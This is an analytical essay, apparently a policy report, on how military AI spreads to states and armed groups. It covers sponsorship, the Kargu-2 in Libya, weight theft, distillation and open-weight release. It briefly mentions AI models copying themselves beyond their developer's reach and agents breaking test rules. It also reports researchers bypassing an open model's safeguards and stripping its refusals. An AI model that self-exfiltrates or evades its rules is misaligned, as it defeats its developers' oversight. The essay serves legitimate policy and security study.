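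A reader of their summary raised a better objection, that some governments could blame an attack on security services that act partly on their own. The reader pointed out that the United States had punished Pakistan only mildly after finding Osama bin Laden there. Press replied that an Iranian adviser who proposed giving two bombs to Hezbollah and then blaming a rogue commander would be hanged. He accepted that a rogue commander could end up with a bomb if a regime collapsed, but the regime would then have lost the weapon, not given it away. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also thought deliberate transfer very unlikely, and the theft of nuclear material a much more realistic danger.

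### What remains of the argument for cheaper weapons

Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, found Lieber and Press's nuclear argument persuasive but thought they might also have asked how to deter states from giving terrorists other military equipment. She noted that a group carrying out an ordinary attack would have collected its equipment from various sources, while a nuclear weapon has few possible sources.

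The Islamic State bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies, which weakens the premise that sponsors are few. A government accused of supplying a group can suggest that the group bought the equipment itself. Investigators may be able to trace a drone by its serial numbers, but target recognition software may have none. If a group's model started as a free download, a copy supplied by a foreign intelligence service could look much like one the group had retrained itself.

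Investigators are also less likely to trace the attacks, because most drone attacks kill few people and small attacks are solved less often. A sponsor might stay anonymous after a single assassination, but is unlikely to do so through a campaign. Suppose investigators trace 40 per cent of small attacks to the group, and can then name the sponsor nine times out of ten (an invented figure). The sponsor has a 36 per cent chance of exposure after one attack and, if the chances are independent, an 89 per cent chance of being exposed at least once after five.

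The premise about retaliation changes most. A government that lost a city would probably go to war with the sponsor, but one that lost four soldiers to a drone would have many reasons not to. It might impose sanctions, bomb the group or do nothing. A leader could therefore accept a high risk of exposure because the likely punishment is bearable, so the claim that only an anonymous sponsor would use terrorists no longer holds.

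Cyber tools are probably the hardest to trace, because intruders can copy one another's programs and a group could buy access to a capable AI model without a government's help. However, Lieber and Press think investigators rely less on physical evidence than on intercepted calls, informants, tips from allies and coercion, all of which would also help after a cyberattack. A powerful country would make that effort if its hospitals lost electricity for a week, but it might not for a stolen payroll file.

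The nuclear argument therefore still works fairly well for the worst uses of military AI. If a group released a shipping container full of autonomous weapons of the kind Stuart Russell fears, the deaths would prompt an enormous investigation, and few governments could have built the weapons. The argument gives much less reason to expect restraint with a few dozen drones carrying target recognition, which a sponsor is more likely to send.

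### Why states arm proxies, and what they cannot control

Deniability can be useful to a sponsor even when nobody believes the denial. A rival that does not want a war can blame only the group and avoid attacking the state behind it. Supplying a group also spares the sponsor's own troops, since the group's members do the fighting and most of the dying. A group with cheap drones can tie down a much richer enemy, as the Islamic State did around Mosul. With military AI, a sponsor might also get its software tested against a real army and receive video to train the next version.

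Sponsors also have good reasons to hold back. The group has its own aims, and may attack someone the sponsor would have left alone, sell what it receives or change sides. Leah suggests that a state can regulate a group's power more easily by giving it limited conventional equipment. A sponsor can ration missiles by stopping shipments, but it cannot take back a model that the group has already copied. An autonomous weapon might weaken the sponsor's control further if the group no longer needed the sponsor's pilots. The sponsor would keep some influence if the model needed regular retraining that only the sponsor's engineers could do.

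A weapon can end up far from its intended user, as one did in Libya. In May 2020, the Libyan government's forces captured a nearly intact Pantsir S-1, a Russian-made air defence system, when Haftar's troops left an air base. An armed group then took it to the town of Zuwarah. After negotiations among the group, the government and a foreign state, it was moved to an airport in Tripoli and kept under Turkish protection to prevent accidental use. The United States later obtained it for a programme that studies foreign weapons.

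### Iran, the Houthis and Hezbollah

Iran's sponsorship of the Houthis does not depend on secrecy. García found that they draw on both Iranian supply and production in Yemen. This makes a particular drone difficult to trace, because the Houthis could have received it complete, assembled it from Iranian parts or built it themselves after Iranian training.

Iran's punishment has not closely followed the nuclear argument either. When the Houthis attacked ships in the Red Sea from late 2023, American and British forces bombed targets in Yemen, although Washington publicly accused Iran of helping. The United States and Israel have since attacked Iran, but they had many other quarrels with it, including its nuclear programme, so it is hard to know how much of the punishment was for arming the Houthis.

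Lieber and Press use Hezbollah's well-known relationship with Iran as their standard example of sponsorship. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?*, they ask whether Israel's leaders would hold back from punishing Tehran if Hezbollah bombed Israel and those leaders suspected Iran of supplying the weapons. Israel would surely punish Iran for a nuclear bomb, but its response to a drone would depend on the damage and on what else was happening at the time.

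Knowing that Iran sponsors Hezbollah does not establish who built the drone that killed four soldiers near Binyamina in 2024, let alone what software it carried. An Iranian weapon can also reach a battlefield through a third party. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya listed an Iranian-made Misagh-2 anti-aircraft missile among the weapons sent to the Libyan government's side, and thought it highly probable that Turkey was responsible for the transfer.

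For both groups, the evidence that Iran supports them is much stronger than the evidence that it has given them AI. If Iran has added target recognition to what it sends, investigators might show it by comparing the software in a captured drone with that in drones from Iran's own forces.

### An Iranian drone from a Russian factory

Russia's Geran is an attack drone based on Iran's Shahed. Early in the war in Ukraine, Iran gave Russia the means to produce it, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky, whose remarks appear in The Kyiv Independent's *'Very dangerous moment'*. The factory at Alabuga, in the Russian region of Tatarstan, started in 2023 by assembling kits from Iran. It now makes the airframes, engines and internal electronics itself, writes Bryen (2026), in *Will Russian Drones Show Up in North Korea?*

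That was shared production, and Russia soon improved on the design. It now flies jet-powered versions, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, which can reach 500 and 600 kilometres an hour. Zelensky also said that Russia supplied drones to Iran, which had provided the original designs, when the United States and Israel attacked it. That claim rests on his word, and his country is at war with Russia.

Estimates of the factory's output vary widely. Bryen cites independent estimates of 5,500 or more drones a month, while the Seoul Shinmun article *'이란식 자폭 드론' 기술 통째로 흡수한 北…평양에서 그대로 복제한다* (2026), which summarises an American think-tank report, puts it at thousands a year. It describes a mix of Iranian design, Chinese money and parts, and North Korean labour. The idea of a single sponsor fits poorly with so many contributors, and Russia has no need to hide its role, since it launches the drones at Ukraine itself.

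These accounts concern engines, airframes, workers and numbers, none of which is AI. A drone of this kind does not need AI to reach a power station. Some versions may carry cameras and target recognition, but a faster engine is not evidence that they do.

### North Korean workers at Alabuga

Several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others, support the claim that Russia is helping North Korea, which is under UN sanctions, to make drones. The best supported part is that North Korean workers are in Russia. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team published a report on these workers in September 2026. A group of governments set up the team after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's expert panel on North Korea in 2024.

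The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* (2026) reports the monitoring team's estimate that as many as 25,000 North Koreans worked in Russia's drone industry. The Korea Times' *N. Korea could bolster drone capabilities through workers at Russian factory* (2026) gives the team's estimate of all North Korean workers in Russia at the end of 2025 as 15,000 to 30,000, and says only that some made military drones. Ukrainian military intelligence put the number assigned to Alabuga at up to 12,000. These figures cover different groups and dates, so they don't necessarily conflict, but they are very uncertain. The monitoring team also reported that Russia used student visas to disguise some of the workers.

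The claim that these workers are learning to build drones is an inference, though a reasonable one. Victor Cha and Joseph Kim, who wrote the American think-tank report that both Korean newspapers cover, expect technicians to return with experience of a mass-production line and of Russia's improvements to the Geran. Tae Yong-ho, a former South Korean lawmaker, thinks North Korea could easily copy the whole factory. That seems doubtful, because a factory needs engines, electronics and suppliers as well as workers who can fit wings.

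The claim that Russia has handed over technology as well is less certain. In October 2026 Zelensky was asked whether Russia had shared its jet drone technology with North Korea, and he answered, "Yes, of course." He presented no evidence in the reported remarks, and Ukraine has an interest in alarming South Korea and its allies. Bryen had written a few weeks earlier that nobody yet knew whether Russia would sell North Korea drones or give it the means to make them. In 2025 Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, said the two countries had agreed to start production in North Korea. In *Вероятный клон российских "Гераней/Шахедов"*, the Ukrainian outlet Focus describes North Korean state news agency photographs of Kim Jong Un at a factory with dozens of drones almost identical in outline to the Shahed-136. It adds that no one can establish the drones' origin for certain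 because North Korea does not publish technical details.

Under adoption-capacity theory, the workers are more important than they may look. North Korea could get a drone's design and software on a memory card, but it needs experience to run a large assembly line, and its workers may be gaining that experience at Alabuga. This would help North Korea produce drones in the numbers that make AI guidance worthwhile, since a shortage of pilots matters little to a force with 20 drones.

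There is still no public evidence that Russia has given North Korea any AI. Kim's claims about AI drones come from his own state media, and accounts of the Alabuga drone factory do not show that North Korean workers there handle targeting software. If Russia wanted to share AI, a few engineers could probably pass it on without involving the assembly workers.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Of these cases, the Kargu-2 comes closest to a documented transfer of military AI. It is a small quadcopter, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, that carries an explosive and dives onto its target. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. STM advertises that its onboard machine learning software works against vehicles and people.

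In 2020 Turkey was helping Libya's UN-backed Government of National Accord fight Haftar. The Panel of Experts listed the Kargu-2 among the weapons transferred in breach of the arms embargo and named Turkey as responsible. Turkish advisers also helped plan operations. The recipients were a government under embargo and its allied armed groups, so this was not simply a case of a state arming insurgents.

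The Panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It gave the Kargu-2 as an example of such a system and also mentioned other loitering munitions, which wait over an area before attacking. It said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

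The passage does not establish that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time, although many newspapers read it that way. It describes the weapons' programming but does not identify an attack in which the software chose the target. The word "or" also leaves unclear which machines attacked which troops. An operator might have picked a truck on a screen and let the drone finish the attack after losing contact, which would not make it an autonomous weapon. However, the word "find" suggests that the software did the searching.

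The Panel did not state that a Kargu-2 killed anyone either, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out. The next paragraph of the Panel's report mentions "significant casualties", which The Verge attributed to Haftar's troops, but the Panel's sentence is about the Pantsir air defence systems that the drones were attacking.

*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Petra Rešlová's teaching case for the Red Cross, reprints an article from The Verge that sets out the disagreement well. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the Panel heavily implied that machine learning had chosen targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could be used that way, but that we do not know whether it was. He also noted that the same fighting involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it harder to attribute casualties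 to any one weapon.

The Panel refers readers to an annex for its claim about the Kargu-2. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* instead reports that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source. In the Panel's report, that footnote follows a later sentence, about a Turkish system that jammed Haftar's drones.

Turkish officials denied the claim. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike, according to The EurAsian Times. That is hard to reconcile with a drone that attacks without a radio link, because cancelling requires one. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for issuing the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Turkish soldiers may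 follow that procedure, but a Libyan fighter who received the drone might not have, and the Panel's passage does not identify who launched it.

If an autonomous attack did happen, it would not have been entirely new. The Panel also listed an Israeli-made Harpy among the weapons sent to the Libyan government's side, without naming the state responsible. The Harpy dates from the 1980s. It circles for up to nine hours, searches for radar signals and dives on the source, with no operator choosing the target. It can do this without machine learning because a radar's transmissions reveal its location. Identifying a truck or a person in a camera image is much harder for software, and can go wrong in more ways.

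The transfer of the Kargu-2 is well documented, and the drone's maker advertises its onboard AI, but evidence of how anyone used it is missing. Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether it is flying itself or a person is flying it, so a video of the attack would not show which was happening. Investigators might find the software in a wreck, but they would also need a record of the mode the operator had selected.

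## When a state loses military AI through theft, copying, capture or open release

Turkey chose to send the Kargu-2 to Libya, but owners can also lose military AI without choosing to. When a drone comes down intact behind enemy lines, the enemy can recover its software, and a file can leave a company's servers without anyone deciding to send it. In both cases the owner has lost control in the sense that it no longer has exclusive possession.

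An owner can lose control of an AI system in this sense while the system still obeys its operators. A stolen model, for example, may follow the thief's instructions perfectly. The reverse can also happen, since an AI agent may break the rules of a test while nobody outside the company gets a copy of it. The two kinds of loss overlap if a model copies itself to computers beyond its developer's reach, a danger that *Securing AI from exfiltration* (multipliercg) lists separately from theft by a person.

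Much of the AI that a state could lose in these ways is not labelled as military. In tests that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published in September 2026, general-purpose models did some military and intelligence tasks that previously required scarce, highly trained experts, including locating people from scraps of information and engineering a drone to hit a moving target. So a company that loses a chatbot's weights may also lose military AI.

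Most of these losses are permanent. An army can recapture or bomb a stolen tank, but the owner of a copied file cannot get the copy back, and may never learn that it exists because the original is still in place.

### Thieves and insiders

Developers spend months and a great deal of money training a model, and anyone who copies the resulting files, called weights, gets the model for almost nothing. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of how companies could protect their weights, and people in the field still use it as a baseline. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the researchers identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimated which sorts of attacker could carry out each.

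RAND sorted attackers into five classes, from least to most capable: amateurs; professionals looking for an easy target; criminal syndicates and disloyal employees; capable intelligence services running routine operations; and leading states running operations they treat as a priority. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these classes. A company at SL3 should be able to stop most criminal syndicates, and one at SL5 should be able to hold out against a leading state that makes stealing its model a priority.

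Nearly all armed groups would fall in the lower three classes, but some sanctioned states would not. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and hackers that skilled might well get past the defenses of a company that has prepared only for criminals. North Korea would still need powerful chips to run a large model, and those are under export controls.

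Companies do not publish their security levels, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website about protecting data centres and weights, guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If that is right, a capable intelligence service could probably steal model weights from most of them.

Since RAND's study, the SL5 Task Force has been working to turn the study's top security level into a standard that companies could adopt, although multipliercg adds that company security teams are also trying not to slow development. Attackers have better tools too. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research measured hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need, and found that the length AI models can complete half the time has doubled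 every 5.7 months since 2024. RAND classifies attackers by their people, money and skill, so a small gang with a capable model might now manage what RAND expected only of a larger organisation. Defenders have the same models, and it is hard to say which side gains more.

Insiders can steal AI secrets without breaking in. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while setting up a business in China. He did not take a model, but files like these help a rival train its own. Employers can restrict copying and watch for unusual downloads. Changing jobs is usually legal, though, and employers can do much less about what people remember when they leave.

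### Copying a model by questioning it

Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so the copier does not need the original's weights. A company is therefore exposed as soon as it sells access to strangers, and it cannot remove the abilities that the copy acquires.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US Congress that month. These accusations are plausible, but they come from competitors, and only the accusers hold the records that would prove them. Such claims can also quickly become accepted as fact. When another Chinese company, Z.ai, released its GLM-5.2 model in June, thezvi's *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* treated its distillation from Claude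 as settled.

Distillation probably copies some abilities better than others. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did well on general tests but badly at turning software flaws into working attacks, and a headline in The Decoder suggested distillation might be the reason. That would make sense if the original model refuses to write such attacks, because the copier would then have few examples to train on.

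But a rival may also catch up on its own. Z.ai built its next model, GLM-5.3, on the same base as GLM-5.2 and got every improvement from further training. Z.ai writes on the download page for the weights, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". If models get better at attacking software as they get better at writing it, a company can lose its exclusive hold on a capability without any theft, distillation or leak.

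A provider can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, limiting each account's queries and looking for accounts that behave alike. It still cannot easily stop someone patient who spreads the copying across thousands of accounts that each look like an ordinary customer's.

### Wreckage

In December 2011 Iran obtained an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, almost undamaged. It displayed what it called a copy in 2014, and in February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officers said was modelled on the Sentinel. Iran took years to copy the aircraft's shape, and it is doubtful that it reproduced much else.

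Copying the software would take far less time. If a drone's maker has not protected the model in its memory, specialists could copy it in an afternoon and put it in their own drones, as long as the camera and processor were similar enough. They could also test the model on pictures of their own vehicles under different netting to learn what it fails to recognise. That may be more useful to them than the copy, since they may already have a vision model but want to know how to hide from the enemy's.

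An army can recover more easily from the capture of a drone's AI model than from the theft of a large general-purpose model. It can retrain the software and update its remaining drones, leaving the enemy with an old version. It can also encrypt the model or have the drone erase it after a crash, although a maker of cheap drones might not include these protections. An army that launches thousands of drones has to assume that the enemy will capture some intact, so it can treat the loss of the model as routine.

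Capture is an unreliable way for an armed group to get military AI. The militia that took the Pantsir to Zuwarah had a valuable machine but soon gave it up. A group that recovers a crashed drone does not also get the developers who could explain how they trained its software.

### Publishing the weights

When a company publishes an open-weight model, it deliberately gives up exclusive possession. Anyone can legally get the whole model at once, and the company can't take it back. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. Publication permanently ends these options, and anyone with the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

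In an early military use of an openly released model, researchers in China built a tool called ChatBIT from a version of Meta's Llama 2, Reuters reported in November 2024. Some of them were from the Academy of Military Science, the army's main research body. The researchers trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer questions on military subjects. In a June 2024 paper, they claimed it outperformed some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, then among the strongest.

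Meta's licence forbade military use, and the company called the army's use unauthorised, but it had no way to enforce the licence against a foreign army that had already downloaded the files. Meta could have prevented the loss only by not publishing the model. It also argued that one outdated model hardly mattered given China's own spending on AI. That was fair, since Chinese companies were soon publishing stronger models than the one these researchers had used. Within days of the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

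The case shows military researchers experimenting with a free model. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and a chatbot described in a paper is far from a fielded weapon. An armed group could have downloaded the same files on the same day, but would have had to find its own 100,000 records and someone to train the model on them.

### How long does a lead last?

A company that keeps its weights secret still loses its lead when someone publishes an equally good model. Researchers estimate the length of that lead by checking how old the best closed models were when an open model first matched them.

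Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on its index of general ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to the group's *Open-weight models* page, the lag was about three months in October 2025.

In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The open models it had tested through most of 2025 trailed by six to ten months. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model from the previous November, though AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

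Other estimates are longer. Lyptus put open models 5.7 months behind on offensive cyber tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind across several fields, as reported in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. His explanation for the differing estimates is that developers may be training their models for the public tests, perhaps without meaning to.

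If a closed model first shows some ability in April 2026, adding each lag to that month gives a date by which an open model should match it.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months | Expected match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 | August 2026 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two open models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 | August to November 2026 |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 | Early October 2026 |
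| CAISI, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4-Pro in several fields | About 8 | December 2026 |
| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Chinese models on private tests | 8 to 10 | December 2026 to February 2027 |

The calculation assumes that a sudden jump takes no longer to copy than ordinary progress. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps it saw in April from two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

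When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described the model as the first that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with comparable abilities had arrived.

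The numbers behind that claim are close. On a set of known flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 per cent), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Chance alone would often produce a gap of that size. CAISI's parent agency put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before August is April, which fits the claim.

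Epoch's figures for cyber ability point to a later date. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier, in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for keeping such models restricted, so it has a reason to present GLM-5.3 as dangerous. But Epoch's index covers cyber ability in general, and an open model could catch up at building attacks before it caught up at everything else.

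Open models had not caught up at the harder task of carrying out a whole attack on a network. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so Kimi K3's one success is weak evidence that it could breach a well-guarded target. By October, GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios for Irregular, while the newest closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in similar but not identical tests, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade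 nätverk i test*.

Open models seem to have caught up first at finding flaws. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, had already reported in July that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos on targeted tests of flaw-finding. An ability that was exclusive in April could therefore stay exclusive for about two months if it was finding flaws, and four or five if it was building attacks. The ability to run a whole attack reliably had stayed exclusive for at least six months.

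Closed competitors can end a company's lead sooner. Epoch AI notes that people have pointed out that GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and did about as well on a range of cyber tests. From Washington's point of view, the capability was still American, though more than one company now had it.

An armed group may have to wait longer than these dates suggest. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, far too many for a laptop, so a group would have to rent computing power or pay for access. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best systems within a year, which would put April's abilities on a good home computer by about April 2027. These measurements cover only general-purpose models, and AISI says its findings cannot be extended beyond cyber tasks, so they do not show how long a state could keep the best target recognition software to itself.

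### The argument over open release

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone in response. According to the Hindustan Times, this was the first time access to the most advanced AI had depended on the American government's permission. The next day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, a model that anyone could download and that was priced at less than a tenth of Fable 5.

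The ban stopped foreigners from using a model that nobody had stolen, and its timing strengthened the case for open release. A hospital in Brazil or a ministry in Kenya that builds its work on a closed American model can lose access overnight. An open model stays available because its provider cannot withdraw it or change it without notice.

AISI, which is very concerned about the risks, lists other benefits of open models. Users can run an open model on their own computers without sending data to its maker, and can adapt it to their work. Outsiders can inspect it, which some safety research requires, including AISI's own. Cheap models help defenders as well as attackers. AISI estimated the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and a small company checking its own network would pay those prices too.

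Much of the case against open release is that no one can reverse it. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers also altered a copy of GLM-5.3 so that it refused less and still did most of its normal work well. A smaller version of GLM-5.3 built a working attack from public information with 20 minutes of human help and $20.40 of computing. The humans were specialists, however, and an amateur might not have known what help the model needed.

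Researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The attackers might have used other tools without open-source agents, so it is difficult to say how much open release contributed.

Restricting access gives defenders time, but this helps only if they can act on it. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A company can therefore repair a flaw and still leave its customers exposed until the fix reaches them.

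As a compromise, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while chosen security partners tested the model, and added systems to screen requests and monitor use. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, saw this as a sign that China's handling of open-model risk was becoming more sophisticated, Baptista and Chen report. Critics replied that the protections would be hard to enforce once others could alter the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent one, under which organisations must register to use the most capable hacking models. A longer delay could still help and would leave everyone free to use the model in the end, but two weeks is less time than many organisations take to install an update.

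## What less advanced states fear

A poor country's army and the insurgents it is fighting can download the same open-weight model. The government may be glad that no foreign supplier can cut off its army's access, but alarmed that the insurgents can't be cut off either. Most governments are in roughly this position, because they buy military technology far more often than they invent it and few expect to build advanced AI themselves.

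In regional declarations, replies to the United Nations and meetings with diplomats, less advanced states describe four separate fears: attack by armed groups using military AI, attack or coercion by states that have it, dependence on foreign suppliers, and denial of useful technology in the name of non-proliferation. A policy that eases one of these fears can easily make another worse, though people often group them together as "the concerns of the global South", a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

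### A border with insurgents on it

Suppose a West African government wants drones with target recognition to watch a long border that insurgents cross. The main supplier countries then agree to sell small AI processors only to buyers who can prove how they will use them. The agreement blocks some of the insurgents' purchases, so the government has a little less to fear from them. But it also blocks the government's own order, or delays it for a year until a licence is granted.

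Export controls may well hurt a less advanced state's army more than the insurgents it fights. The army buys through contracts that export officials can read, while the insurgents buy second-hand farm quadcopters or use front companies, as the Islamic State did. Exempting governments from the controls would help the army, though insurgents could still overrun its bases and take its drones.

A powerful state might instead offer the government a complete system, with engineers and software updates. The government would get drones for its border, but the supplier could threaten to stop the updates whenever the two countries quarrel. An open-weight model running on ordinary hardware would avoid that dependence, but the insurgents could use it too. Limits on the great powers' own weapons would make an attack by one of them less likely but would not address the insurgents' drones.

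A state's fear of an armed group is sometimes partly a fear of the government that supplies it. The United Arab Emirates, for example, fears both the Houthis and Iran, which supplies them. A ban on supplying such groups would ease both fears.

### What regional groups have declared

Latin American and Caribbean governments were the first to issue a joint text outside the UN. In February 2023, after a conference in Costa Rica, 33 of them called for urgent negotiation of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Significant act of political leadership as 33 Latin American and Caribbean States*. The passages of this Belén communiqué quoted by Human Rights Watch (2023) are about keeping human control over force, to prevent "further dehumanization of warfare" and to hold individuals and states accountable for what the weapons do. These are mostly worries about how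 states fight, and a rule requiring human control would not restrain gangs as it would the armies of states that signed it.

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a bloc made up mostly of small island states, had a different emphasis in the declaration it adopted in Port of Spain that September. Its members called for a treaty that would take into account non-proliferation, "the risks of diversion to non-state actors", law enforcement and border security. CARICOM writes in its account of the conference that wars and humanitarian law have dominated the global discussion, and it presents its concern about criminals as the region's contribution.

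Few Caribbean governments expect an invasion, but many struggle with gangs that use smuggled guns, so they have reason to think first about weapons that leak from somebody else's arsenal. The bloc's agency for crime and security hosted the conference, which may also explain the emphasis on criminals. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, helped organise it, so the call for a treaty was to be expected, but the passage on criminals seems to reflect the region's own concerns more clearly.

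ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024) expresses both West African governments' fear of armed groups and their wish for technology. Meeting in Freetown in April 2024, the governments warned that autonomous weapons may become "increasingly easy to replicate and easily fungible", or interchangeable. The weapons would then be easy to trade and could reach criminal networks, terrorists and other armed groups. The communiqué also attributes worsening terrorism and armed conflict in the region to inadequate international regulation of the arms traffic.

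allAfrica reported that one speaker at the conference feared that insurgents and criminals would use autonomous weapons to destabilise legitimate governments. Sierra Leone, the host country, had faced an insurgency in the 1990s, when Charles Taylor, later president of neighbouring Liberia, helped to arm rebels there. An international court convicted him for it in 2012.

The same communiqué describes AI as a possible source of economic growth and better lives "if equitably developed and shared", and warns that unequal development could deepen existing inequalities. West African governments therefore want tighter rules for weapons and wider sharing of technology. These demands are compatible as long as someone can tell weapons from civilian tools, which is hard when the same truck-recognition software can be used for both. The communiqué doesn't specify who would make that distinction or mention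 dependence on foreign suppliers.

The Freetown text may not reflect the views of Mali and Burkina Faso, the governments with the most recent experience of armed drones flown by a non-state group, JNIM. Both had announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS.

### What governments wrote to the UN

The UN secretary-general has asked every government for its views twice, first on autonomous weapons and then on other military uses of AI. Contributors to the first report included 73 states (Klare and Liang 2024, *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*).

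In the United Nations report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), states worried about terrorist and criminal groups getting autonomous weapons. Several also feared that such weapons would make states readier to use force. A government that risks few of its own soldiers has less to lose by starting a fight, and the country it attacks may be unable to inflict similar losses. Some feared that the risks would fall disproportionately on the global South.

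Controlling the spread of autonomous weapons can conflict with access to the technology. One suggestion was that existing export control groups could deal with proliferation, and the reply was that there must be "no undue restrictions" on transfers. A separate argument was that prohibitions should not hinder peaceful or legitimate defensive uses.

The UN's summary seldom names the governments behind a view. It attributes some points to "several States" and introduces others with "the view was expressed", which could mean a single government. The exchange about export controls is reported in the second way, so it is unclear how many governments agreed. The summary also records a warning against using autonomous weapons to seek "absolute military superiority and hegemony". This wording closely resembles China's usual diplomatic language, so it is poor evidence of what less advanced states think.

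Dependence is easier to find in the second report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). States listed "excessive reliance on external providers" among the technological risks, along with design flaws and poor testing. They also worried about widening technological gaps between countries. In these replies, governments also pointed out that no multilateral framework controls the spread of weapons that use AI.

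In their replies, states named border security, counter-terrorism and the detection of illegal weapons programmes among the possible uses of AI. A government fighting insurgents would want AI for all of these, so a refusal would hurt it. It would need much of the same technology that it wants to keep from the insurgents.

African and Caribbean governments are nearly absent from this written record. Egypt was the only African government among the 31 that replied to the second request by the April 2025 deadline. Egypt, Malawi and Sierra Leone had replied in time to the first, and Nigeria signed a joint reply with 13 others. No CARICOM member appears in either list of replies, although the bloc had adopted its declaration less than a year before the first deadline. The two reports alone therefore understate these regions' fears.

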